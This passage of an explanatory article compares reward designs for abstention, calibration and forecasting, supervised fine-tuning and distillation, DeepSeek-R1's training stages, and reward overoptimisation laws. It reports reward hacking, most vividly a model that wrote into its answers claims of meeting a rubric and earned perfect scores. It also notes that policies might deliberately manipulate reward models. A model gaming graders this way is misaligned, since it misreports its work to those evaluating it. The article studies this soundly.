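Training with the right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost no abstentions. When given documents, the model trained with the three-valued reward was 7.8 points less accurate than the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but its error rate was 28.9 points lower, so it avoided nearly four wrong answers for every right one it lost. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest.

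Wei and colleagues also tried giving −0.5 or +0.5 for an abstention, which moves the confidence needed to justify a guess from 50% to 25% or 75%. As expected, the model abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was higher, on 15.4% of CRAG questions at −0.5, 24.0% at zero and 33.7% at +0.5. They conclude that zero works best, but their main score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is the same as the reward that gives zero for an abstention. If the score gave half a point for an abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would beat the one trained with zero by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how bad a wrong answer is for the person asking.

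A fixed penalty for wrong answers gives the model one attitude to risk, but someone checking a drug dose wants more caution than someone playing a pub quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) follows a proposal by Kalai and colleagues and trains the model on prompts that state how confident it must be before it answers. According to the paper, an earlier team tried this and found that its model did not learn to behave differently at different confidence targets.

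The three-valued reward can also teach a model to abstain on every question. *KARL* (2026) reports runs in which abstention rose early in training until this happened. Hard questions produce many groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups GRPO always reinforces abstaining. Once all the responses in a group abstain, their rewards are identical and learning stops, even if the model could have answered the question. Wei and colleagues' runs did not collapse in this way, so the risk presumably depends on how hard the questions are for the model at the start.

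*KARL* tries to avoid the collapse by adjusting the reward to an estimate of what the current policy knows. *REIN* (2026) makes a similar estimate by sampling several answers and counting a question as within the policy's knowledge if at least one is correct. A policy that guesses, with a 10% chance of being right on each try, would pass that test 81% of the time with 16 samples. Both methods estimate what the model knows by comparing its answers with the correct ones, so they need an answer key, as Wei and colleagues' method does.

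### Rewards for stated confidence

Instead of choosing between an answer and "I don't know", a model can give its best answer along with a probability that it is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). If q is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

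R = correct − (q − correct)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1 if stated with complete confidence and 0 if stated with zero confidence. If the policy's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, claiming certainty gives an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Stating 30% gives 0.09, the highest possible average for that answer. In general, a policy that states its actual chance p of being right gets an average reward of p², so its reward also rises when it finds an answer that is more likely to be right.

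Changing the penalty can easily remove this second property. Under the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade probabilities, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 30% earns about −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the policy gets a higher reward for it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, finds that it can happen on practical datasets and works out which rewards prevent it.

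Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
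|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The six datasets not used for training included mathematics and general knowledge. Ordinary answer-graded RL made calibration worse on these datasets. RLCR improved it, but the remaining error of 0.21 is still large. A model with that error might be right 59% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%.

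Other researchers have had less success. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, at 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. The paper cautions that its runs were only lightly tuned. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. The policy can learn only from the confidence values it samples, so if every response to a question states 92% confidence, GRPO has no lower number to reinforce. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that stated confidences cluster at a few values, and that right and wrong answers share these values, even after training with RLCR. It proposes training a confidence output directly by gradient instead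 of having the model write a number as text.

RLCR needs an answer key too, because the squared term compares the stated confidence with whether the answer was right. *CalibraRL* (2026) also needs one, since it gets confidence from the model's token probabilities but judges correctness against a set of acceptable answers. All of these rewards help with facts the model doesn't know, as long as the trainers know them.

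### When the trainers have no answer

Trainers who don't have the answer to the award question can't give a right answer +1 or a wrong one −1. They could reward "I don't know" on every question for which they lack the answer, but a model that knows the winner would then learn to withhold the name, because the reward would depend on what the trainers know rather than on what the model knows.

DeepSeek's reward model does not solve this problem either. To train it, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, in varying order, and averaged the results. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as a way to reduce bias from the order of the responses, but it can't supply a fact that V3 lacks. If V3 wrongly identifies Schmidhuber as the award's winner, it can prefer the wrong name in all four comparisons. Developers can also treat the policy's most frequent answer as the correct one,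 which fails in the same way when that answer is wrong.

Trainers can look for evidence instead. If a search finds a reliable list of winners, that list can serve as the answer key for ordinary answer-graded RL. Trainers can also give the policy the documents, but that does not teach it when to trust them. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, documents raised the untrained model's share of right answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its share of wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it abstained less. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks, wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. Retrieved documents can be irrelevant or mistaken, and the untrained model often answered anyway.

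If no evidence turns up, the remaining option is to teach abstention or calibration on questions with known answers and rely on it to carry over to the rest. Wei and colleagues' results offer some support for this. On MuSiQue, which they had not used in training, the model with access to documents answered 15.9% of questions wrongly after training with the three-valued reward, compared with 73.7% after training with the right-or-wrong reward. But RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 elsewhere, which suggests that confidence becomes less trustworthy as questions move away from the training data. Researchers can directly test calibration only on questions whose answers they have.

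Trainers could also use Shi and colleagues' method, because they can write a question that has no answer without knowing any hidden fact. But a problem with a missing number contains a visible reason to refuse. The award question looks the same whether or not the reader knows the winner, so learning to spot defective problems may not help with it.

### When nobody has the answer yet

When a model answers a question about the future, the correct answer is not yet known, but it usually will be later. *Future-as-Label* (2026) treats such questions as an extension of answer-graded RL in which the verifier becomes available after a delay. Nobody has to write the answers by hand, and the model's forecast normally has no effect on the outcome.

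Most researchers avoid the wait by using events that have already happened and hiding the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested its forecasts on 1,265 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and gave the model news headlines from before a set date. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that had to find its own evidence, using more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. The policy searched the web, read pages and looked up financial data, while several layers of filters kept out anything published after each question's cutoff date. The policy then gave a probability and was rewarded according to its Brier score against the real outcome.

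The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time, and it went through the questions once. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.5, the one named among four larger models using the same search tools, scored 0.256. With so few questions, a difference of 0.002 is best read as a tie, though Afifi and colleagues describe it as finishing ahead. Matching that model at about 5% of its running cost is the more solid result. They also report that their policy's lead was widest on questions where the betting market was undecided.

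When a model is tested on past events, it may recall the outcome instead of predicting it, either because a page revealing the outcome got past the filters or because the outcome appeared in its original training text. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by asking about events that have not happened yet. It stores each prediction with the steps that led to it, waits for the event, and then fills in the reward and updates the policy. A question that takes three months to resolve therefore produces no training signal for three months.

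The Brier score rewards honest probabilities on average, but *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on events seen at several dates, warns that GRPO's update may not preserve this incentive. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the policy makes two forecasts, 80% and 90%. Both are too high, and the lower one gets the better average Brier reward, −0.22 against −0.25. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two the forecast with the better score always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, no matter how far apart their scores are. The 90% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4 and training pushes the policy further from the truth. If the developers subtract the mean but do not divide, the 90% forecast's large loss when the event does not happen keeps its full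 weight, and the 80% forecast gets the higher average advantage.

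## What can supervised examples do in place of a reward?

Developers who cannot grade a model's poems can still train it on poems that somebody has already approved. This method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), was DeepSeek's first workaround for writing and factual questions.

During SFT, the model writes nothing of its own. It reads a prompt together with an example response, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Training then raises the probability of the token that the example contains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, writes the quantity that training lowers as

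loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt, y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the example response, and the sum runs over all T tokens. DeepSeek's sample poem about tentacles contains the line "A secret stirs in the ocean deep". If the model gives "deep" a 10% chance after "ocean", that token adds 2.30 to the sum. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 90% it adds 0.11. The prompt's tokens provide context but do not count towards the loss.

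The formula doesn't depend on whether the poem is good. Somebody judged its quality before training began, by writing, choosing or approving it, so training needs no verifier, reward model or judge. The update resembles GRPO's update for a response with a positive advantage, except that the response comes from outside the model and always counts as good. SFT has no counterpart to a negative advantage, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid. It also learns an example's weaknesses along with its strengths. The poem's first stanza already ends in "all along", which slightly spoils the last line's surprise, and the loss treats that choice the same as the ending the user asked for.

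In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT) crucial for creative writing and open-ended question answering, but add that SFT alone may keep a model from improving its reasoning through exploration.

### The examples behind R1

DeepSeek built two supervised sets for R1. The first, which it calls cold-start data, is a few thousand reasoning problems with solutions. R1-Zero generated several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format, using automatic filters to remove repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest using their versions as examples, and people checked the results again.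 R1-Zero had given only the bare answer after its reasoning, so DeepSeek used its existing chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to write a short solution to follow the reasoning.

The verifier confirmed that the answers in these examples were correct, and people approved the style. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the choice of style as mainly a product decision, because users find reasoning more engaging when the model writes "I". The paper also warns that this first-person voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

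The second set has 804,745 examples. The last column below is calculated from DeepSeek's counts and average lengths.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The general examples include creative writing, role-playing and open-ended questions. For writing, factual questions and translation, DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data. To add reasoning to this data, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before answering for some tasks, but not for simple messages such as "hello". DeepSeek wanted the reasoning to use short paragraphs and a conversational tone, and to begin by working out what the user needs, including unstated needs. Human annotators then checked the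 outputs for accuracy.

The tentacles poem comes from this set. The reasoning before it interprets the requested ending as a sign that the user wants a twist, then chooses an underwater treasure hunt, compares two rhyme schemes and plans four-line stanzas. An annotator can confirm that the poem ends in the requested words, but little else in it can be checked for accuracy. Somebody still had to decide that the poem was worth imitating, and *DeepSeek-R1* does not explain how.

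According to the paper's limitations section, the supervised data for such tasks comes from human annotation. In the more detailed account, people mostly edit and check text written by models.

A set of 177,812 examples is small by some comparisons but not others. These examples make up 22% of the second set but only 6% of its tokens, because mathematics and code come with much longer reasoning. R1-Zero made about 30 times as many graded attempts, but DeepSeek used only 66,000 general prompts in the reinforcement learning that followed the supervised training. The supervised training was not short. With 128 examples per batch and two to three passes over the data, the second set takes between 12,600 and 18,900 updates, more than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. SFT requires less grading because somebody has to approve each example only once, however often the model trains on it.

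The number of poems and stories among the general examples is unknown. In the blog post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a critic who reviewed DeepSeek's paper complains that the supplement gives detailed counts but omits where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, and whether it contains bias or raises copyright problems. This criticism is fair for the writing data, since the description "Parts of V3's data" doesn't identify who wrote the stories or what the annotators rejected. It is slightly too broad for the data as a whole, because DeepSeek names two programming competition sites, Codeforces and AtCoder, as sources of coding problems. Outsiders can't retrain the model with the writing examples left out to see what they contributed, because DeepSeek released only the model's weights, code for running it and a sample of the data.

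### What changed after each supervised stage

Dev1, the version trained on the cold-start data, scored about 25 points higher than R1-Zero on both AlpacaEval and IF-Eval, but 19 points lower on AIME. On the Chinese mathematics olympiad, it scored 58.0%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero.

The second supervised stage produced Dev3, which the table compares with Dev2, the version before it, and with V3.

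| Benchmark | Dev2 | Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 73.2 | 75.6 | 85.5 |
| IF-Eval | 72.0 | 78.1 | 86.1 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 49.6 |
| SimpleQA | 28.2 | 24.9 | 24.9 |

DeepSeek credits the gains on AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot to the non-reasoning and software engineering examples. The AlpacaEval score rose 6.3 points, a third as much as the Aider-Polyglot score. Dev3 still scored 8 to 10 points below V3 on the first three benchmarks, despite training on some of the same data. V3 had gone through reinforcement learning after its SFT and Dev3 had not, which may explain part of that gap.

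These comparisons are weaker evidence for SFT than they look. Both supervised stages started from V3-Base, so Dev1's lower AIME score does not mean that the examples destroyed any skill R1-Zero had learned. Dev2 and Dev3 likewise have different training histories, and the step between them changes the mathematics, code and writing data together. Isolating the effect of the writing examples would require a version of Dev3 trained without them, and the paper reports no such run.

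Another confound is that DeepSeek showed the judge only the text after the reasoning, to reduce its bias towards long responses. On reasoning problems, R1-Zero wrote just the final answer there, while the cold-start examples taught Dev1 to write a full solution. If R1-Zero was as terse with ordinary requests, the judge was comparing an almost bare reply with a complete one from GPT-4. Much of the 25-point gain on AlpacaEval could then come from Dev1 learning to write its full response after the reasoning, where the judge could see it. That would be a real improvement for users, who also want a complete reply, but only weak evidence that the prose itself was better.

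### When examples make a model worse

SFT on conversations can also backfire. Besides their reinforcement learning runs, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base with three passes over 5,000 examples. They trained one version on worked mathematics solutions and the other on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
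| Base model | 26.5 | 4.3 | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 |
| SFT on mathematics | 25.5 | 5.2 | 65.8 | 14.8 | 62.2 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 12.6 | 2.6 | 46.2 | 2.2 | 64.6 |

Training on the conversations halved the Arena-Hard score, although they were the examples closest to what that benchmark tests. It also lowered the MATH500 score by 25 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward model, on 5,000 chat prompts from a different collection, had raised the same base model's Arena-Hard score to 79.4.

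The dataset is the most likely cause of the poor result. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) describes UltraChat as 774,000 dialogues that two copies of ChatGPT-Turbo wrote by talking to each other. The conversations date from 2023, two years before Qwen3-4B-Base came out, and the newer model may already have been able to write better responses than the ones it was trained to imitate. Yin and colleagues included the run only as a baseline, so it shows the effect of one poor choice of examples. A better set of 5,000 conversations might have raised the score.

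The best-known evidence for careful selection is *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 examples with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. The forum examples include 150 pieces from a Reddit community for creative writing, such as love poems and short science fiction stories. The researchers picked each of these by hand instead of relying only on users' votes, because the most popular posts on Reddit are often jokes.

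Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Those competitors are long out of date, but the result is still remarkable for 1,000 examples. R1's general examples contain more than 300 times as much text as LIMA's.

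Zhou and colleagues explain this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which proposes that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If they are right, a few thousand examples can be enough to make the writing of a model like Dev1 far more pleasant to read, but they will not improve the model's poetry beyond what pretraining allows.

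In smaller tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues found that the quality and variety of examples mattered more than their quantity. Training on 2,000 filtered answers from the question site Stack Exchange raised scores by half a point on a six-point scale compared with training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Adding more examples without more varied prompts improved scores very little. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) cites several later studies that also improved their results by discarding most of their data.

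A good example is harder to define. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested simple measures that other researchers had used to select data. For each measure, they sorted the examples into low, middle and high groups with about the same amount of text and trained a separate model on each group. The best predictor of an example's usefulness was its response ratio, the share of its text that is answer rather than prompt. This makes sense when the loss counts only response tokens, since a long question with a one-word answer offers little to learn from. But the ratio doesn't help in choosing the better of two poems of the same length for the same prompt, because it is the same for both.

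Developers can't rely on the loss to judge quality either. Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, did not track the quality of their model's responses. They therefore chose by hand when to stop training, using responses to 50 extra prompts. With SFT, they didn't have to grade every response during training, but someone still had to grade the results.

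### What imitation cannot supply

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that copying human examples limits a model's performance to the level of those examples. The argument is about reasoning, where the researchers wanted the model to find methods that people would not think of, but it also applies to poetry, because training a model to imitate average poems does not teach it to write better ones.

Developers can raise the cap by selecting which examples to train on. Dev3's reasoning examples, which DeepSeek had filtered for correctness, were better than the typical output of the model that wrote them. Developers can also sample ten poems and keep the best, but somebody has to judge which is best. This grading problem is milder than in reinforcement learning because the grader makes each choice once, before training, so the policy can't adapt to the grader's weaknesses over thousands of steps.

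Factual questions raise a different problem, because imitation can train a model to state facts it hasn't learned. Suppose the examples include the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, with the answer Michio Sugeno. An annotator can check the answer against a list of winners and approve it. But if the fact was rare in the pretraining data, the model gives the name a low probability at first, and training reduces the loss by making the name more likely. The model may memorise this winner, but for other awards it learns only to name somebody confidently.

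Supervised examples that say "I don't know" are no safer than rewarding that answer without an answer key, because whoever writes the example needs to know what the model knows. DeepSeek's annotators checked whether answers were accurate, which doesn't show what the model knows.

The SimpleQA scores were lower after both supervised stages, which fits this problem, but they can't confirm it because they count only correct answers.

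### Correcting the model's own text

In SFT, a model also trains only on text it did not generate. When it later answers a user, it has to continue its own text, and an awkward opening line can lead to a context that none of the training examples covered.

On-policy distillation tries to fix this by having the model in training, called the student, write the response. A stronger model, the teacher, reads the same text and assigns probabilities to the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student has written "We dove for pearls, for", the teacher might give "gold" a 50% chance, "silver" 20% and other words the rest. The student learns from all of these probabilities, whereas an SFT example would show it only one word.

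*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study from New York University and Meta, compared SFT and distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning on health and science questions. The reward in that later stage came from a judge that graded each response against a rubric. Both methods showed the rubric to the teacher but not to the student. For SFT, the teacher wrote four complete responses to each prompt for the student to imitate, while for distillation it only supplied probabilities for the student's own text.

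The table gives rubric scores for two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on held-out questions. A response that meets every desired criterion and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 1. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was not used in training and had to quote supporting text from the response before giving credit for content.

| Training | HealthBench, Qwen | ResearchQA, Qwen | RubricHub Science, Qwen | HealthBench, Llama |
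|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.602 |
| SFT only | 0.513 | 0.598 | 0.682 | 0.471 |
| Distillation only | 0.582 | 0.614 | 0.705 | 0.501 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 | 0.526 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.634 |

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning performed best in every column, and on all three benchmarks with a smaller student. Its lead over SFT followed by reinforcement learning ranged from 0.014 to 0.108. For Llama, SFT followed by reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone.

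A student's score before reinforcement learning did not predict its score afterwards well. On HealthBench, the smaller student scored 0.527 after SFT and 0.495 after distillation, but reinforcement learning raised these scores to 0.612 and 0.632 respectively. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, more SFT before reinforcement learning led to lower final scores, while longer distillation did not.

Wang and colleagues suspect that SFT concentrates the student's probabilities too heavily on the teacher's wording. In the smaller student, which they examined most closely, next-token choices were less varied after SFT than after distillation. The Olmo models' stories also lost most of their variety during SFT. GRPO can only learn from differences between responses, so it has less to learn from when a student keeps writing nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues caution that higher variety alone does not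 explain the better results.

They also conclude that distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning, because it scored below direct reinforcement learning on all three benchmarks during training. But those scores came from Qwen3-32B, the same judge that supplied the rewards. Under the independent judge, distillation alone and SFT alone both beat reinforcement learning alone on RubricHub Science, with distillation scoring 0.705 to reinforcement learning's 0.651. The evidence supports combining the stages more strongly than it supports the claim that reinforcement learning beats imitation.

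The choice of examples also affected how much reward hacking appeared later. In one comparison on RubricHub Science, a keyword search flagged responses that mentioned the rubric or praised their own correctness and structure. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, it flagged 75.2% of responses from the model that had started with SFT and 1.7% from the model that had started with distillation. When a physics question asked for a derivation, the SFT model wrote that it had provided one and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The response received a perfect score. When Wang and colleagues told the judge to give no credit for such claims, the SFT model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

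They think the habit may have come from the examples. The teacher was instructed to maximise its rubric score, so some of its responses may have included claims of success alongside real content. A student that copies whole responses learns both, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whichever the judge rewards. But in a separate run without that instruction, reinforcement learning after SFT still led to outlines that earned credit for content they did not contain.

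A reward model or judge can therefore amplify a flaw that was harmless in a few examples. Distillation reduced that risk here, but it requires a teacher that is better than the student, which a company training its most capable model may not have. The students also levelled off well below their teachers. Wang and colleagues tested only health and science questions. Unlike a poem, these can be graded with a rubric that lists facts a good answer should contain.

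## Why limit reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps?

DeepSeek's other workaround was to keep reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks short. It trained Dev3, the model from the second supervised stage, for another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning to produce R1. The first 1,300 steps used only reasoning problems. For the last 400, DeepSeek added general prompts, such as requests for poems, and reward models to score the responses. *DeepSeek-R1* explains the limit in one sentence, warning that more steps with a preference reward may lead to reward hacking.

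The preference phase was small compared with R1-Zero's training. If DeepSeek kept its earlier batches of 32 questions with 16 responses each, 400 steps covered 12,800 questions and 204,800 responses. Those responses equal about 4% of R1-Zero's graded attempts, and the questions include at most a fifth of the 66,000 general prompts that DeepSeek had collected.

### Building the helpfulness reward

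To score responses that no answer key covers, DeepSeek first used V3 as a judge. It gave V3 a user's request and two candidate responses, and instructed it to write its own response first, compare both candidates with it, and correct any mistakes it found. V3 then had to consider whether each candidate was helpful, relevant, concise and, where the request called for it, creative. Finally, it chose one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one response through a tie to "significantly better" for the other.

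DeepSeek averaged V3's four judgments of each pair and kept only the pairs whose two scores differed by more than 1, which left 66,000. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, so that the reward model would not just learn to favour long ones.

The paper does not explain how verdicts became scores. If "significantly better" counted as 2 and "slightly better" as 1, four verdicts of "slightly better" would average exactly 1, and DeepSeek would have dropped the pair. The reward model would then have learned mostly from clear cases. This is a sensible way to remove unreliable labels, but it gives the model little training in choosing between two good poems of similar quality, which it must do once the policy writes well.

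The reward model had the same architecture as R1, plus an extra output that produces a single number. DeepSeek trained it for one pass over the pairs, about 258 updates. During reinforcement learning, it scored only the final response, not the reasoning before it, so that the preference reward would interfere less with how the policy reasons. The harmlessness model scored both together. The reward model's training texts were at most 8,192 tokens long, but DeepSeek set no limit on the responses it scored later, so some could be longer than any it was trained on.

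The resulting reward predicts V3's verdicts, which are only an estimate of what users want. Training can exploit errors in either the prediction or the estimate.

### Rising reward, falling code scores

A chart in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model. Over about 700 steps, the reward rises while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. The drop is at most eight percentage points, since the axis for the share of problems solved on the first attempt runs only from 28% to 36%. DeepSeek's researchers explain that reward hacking can show up as weaker performance on complex reasoning.

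The chart is weak evidence for a limit of 400 steps. DeepSeek does not identify the model or the mix of prompts, state when the decline began, or say whether a second run gave the same result. It also reports no measure of writing quality for the run.

Codeforces is an odd test of reward hacking here, because the reward model was supposed to measure helpfulness on general requests. To show that the policy had hacked this reward in the strict sense, DeepSeek would need a better measure of helpfulness that stalled or fell as the reward rose. Training on even a perfect reward for poems might reduce a model's programming skill, because it changes the same weights that the model uses for code. The chart shows that a preference reward can rise while other skills decline, which is a good reason to be careful with it, but it doesn't show whether the model's poems got worse.

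### What R1 gained from its last stage

The final stage raised R1's scores on both preference benchmarks by a wide margin.

| Benchmark | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |

These figures cover all 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek reports no scores from step 1,300, just before it added the preference rewards. But most of the gain in the first two rows probably came after that step, because DeepSeek's earlier run on reasoning problems, between Dev1 and Dev2, had done little for either benchmark. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points over the stage, so any damage of the kind shown in the chart was smaller than the gain from the reasoning problems.

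The Arena-Hard score is not an independent check, because V3 judged the reward model's training pairs with Arena-Hard's prompt format. R1 was therefore trained on criteria that the benchmark later applied. The benchmark uses a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which makes the score slightly more independent. AlpacaEval used the same GPT-4 Turbo judge with its own prompt. R1 closed about two thirds of the remaining distance to 100 on each benchmark, so the shared prompt format gave it no obvious extra advantage on Arena-Hard. But both results could reflect preferences that language models share.

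Human votes offer better evidence. On Chatbot Arena, users compare responses from two anonymous models. In its style-corrected ranking on 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model, so people evidently liked the finished model. Dev3 was not on Chatbot Arena, so the votes can't show how much the last 400 steps contributed.

### Why a short run can work

To detect when further training starts to make a policy worse, researchers need a measure of quality that they trust, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels and used PPO to train a policy against each one. Because the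 large model could score any response, they could track both the smaller model's score (the proxy reward) and the large model's score (the reference reward) throughout each run.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the reference reward rose, peaked and then fell. Its path fitted a simple formula:

reference reward = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, which measures how far training has moved the policy. The logarithm is natural, and the starting policy has a reward of zero. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement fades. One value of the constant a worked for reward models of all sizes, while b was smaller for larger reward models.

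The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. The slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the best distance is

d = exp(a/b − 1)

At the best distance, the reference reward is b × d. The gain falls to zero when a − b log d = 0, or d = exp(a/b). This is always about 2.72 times the best distance.

In an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.3, the reward peaks at 3.09 when d is exp(2.33), or 10.3, and falls back to zero when d is exp(3.33), or 28.0. These values are very sensitive to the quality of the reward model. If b were 0.2, the peak would move to d = 54.6.

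Gao and colleagues also found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Its square root, d, therefore grows roughly in proportion to the steps, so a limit on steps works as a rough limit on distance. If the invented run reaches its peak at step 400, it goes like this:

| Step | d | Reference reward | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 1.85 | 60% |
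| 200 | 5.2 | 2.62 | 85% |
| 400 | 10.3 | 3.09 | 100% |
| 800 | 20.6 | 1.90 | 61% |
| 1,087 | 28.0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column is the same for any positive a and b. A run that stops at half the best distance loses 15% of the possible gain, while one that goes to twice the best distance loses 39%. Developers who don't know where the peak is are therefore better off stopping too early than too late, and they can still get most of the gain because the curve is steepest at the start.

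Gao and colleagues identify two causes of the curve. The first is random error in the reward model. If the error in a poem's score varies as much as the poem's true quality, selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the poem's favor, and only half of any gain in the score is real. Random error alone slows improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the decline mainly to responses that no longer resemble the ones the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better among its training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. DeepSeek balanced lengths to prevent this, but any other feature that correlated with quality in V3's pairs, such as vivid imagery, could cause the same problem.

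DeepSeek cannot calculate where to stop from the formula. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and R1's was more than 200 times larger, which should mean a smaller b and a later peak. But the researchers warn that their laws may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which theirs were not. They also measured only the gap between the proxy and the model that labelled its data, which leaves out any further gap between the labels and what people want.

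### How the law has held up

The curve also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the reference reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. This suggests that DeepSeek's balanced lengths were useful but could not have made a long run safe.

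Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

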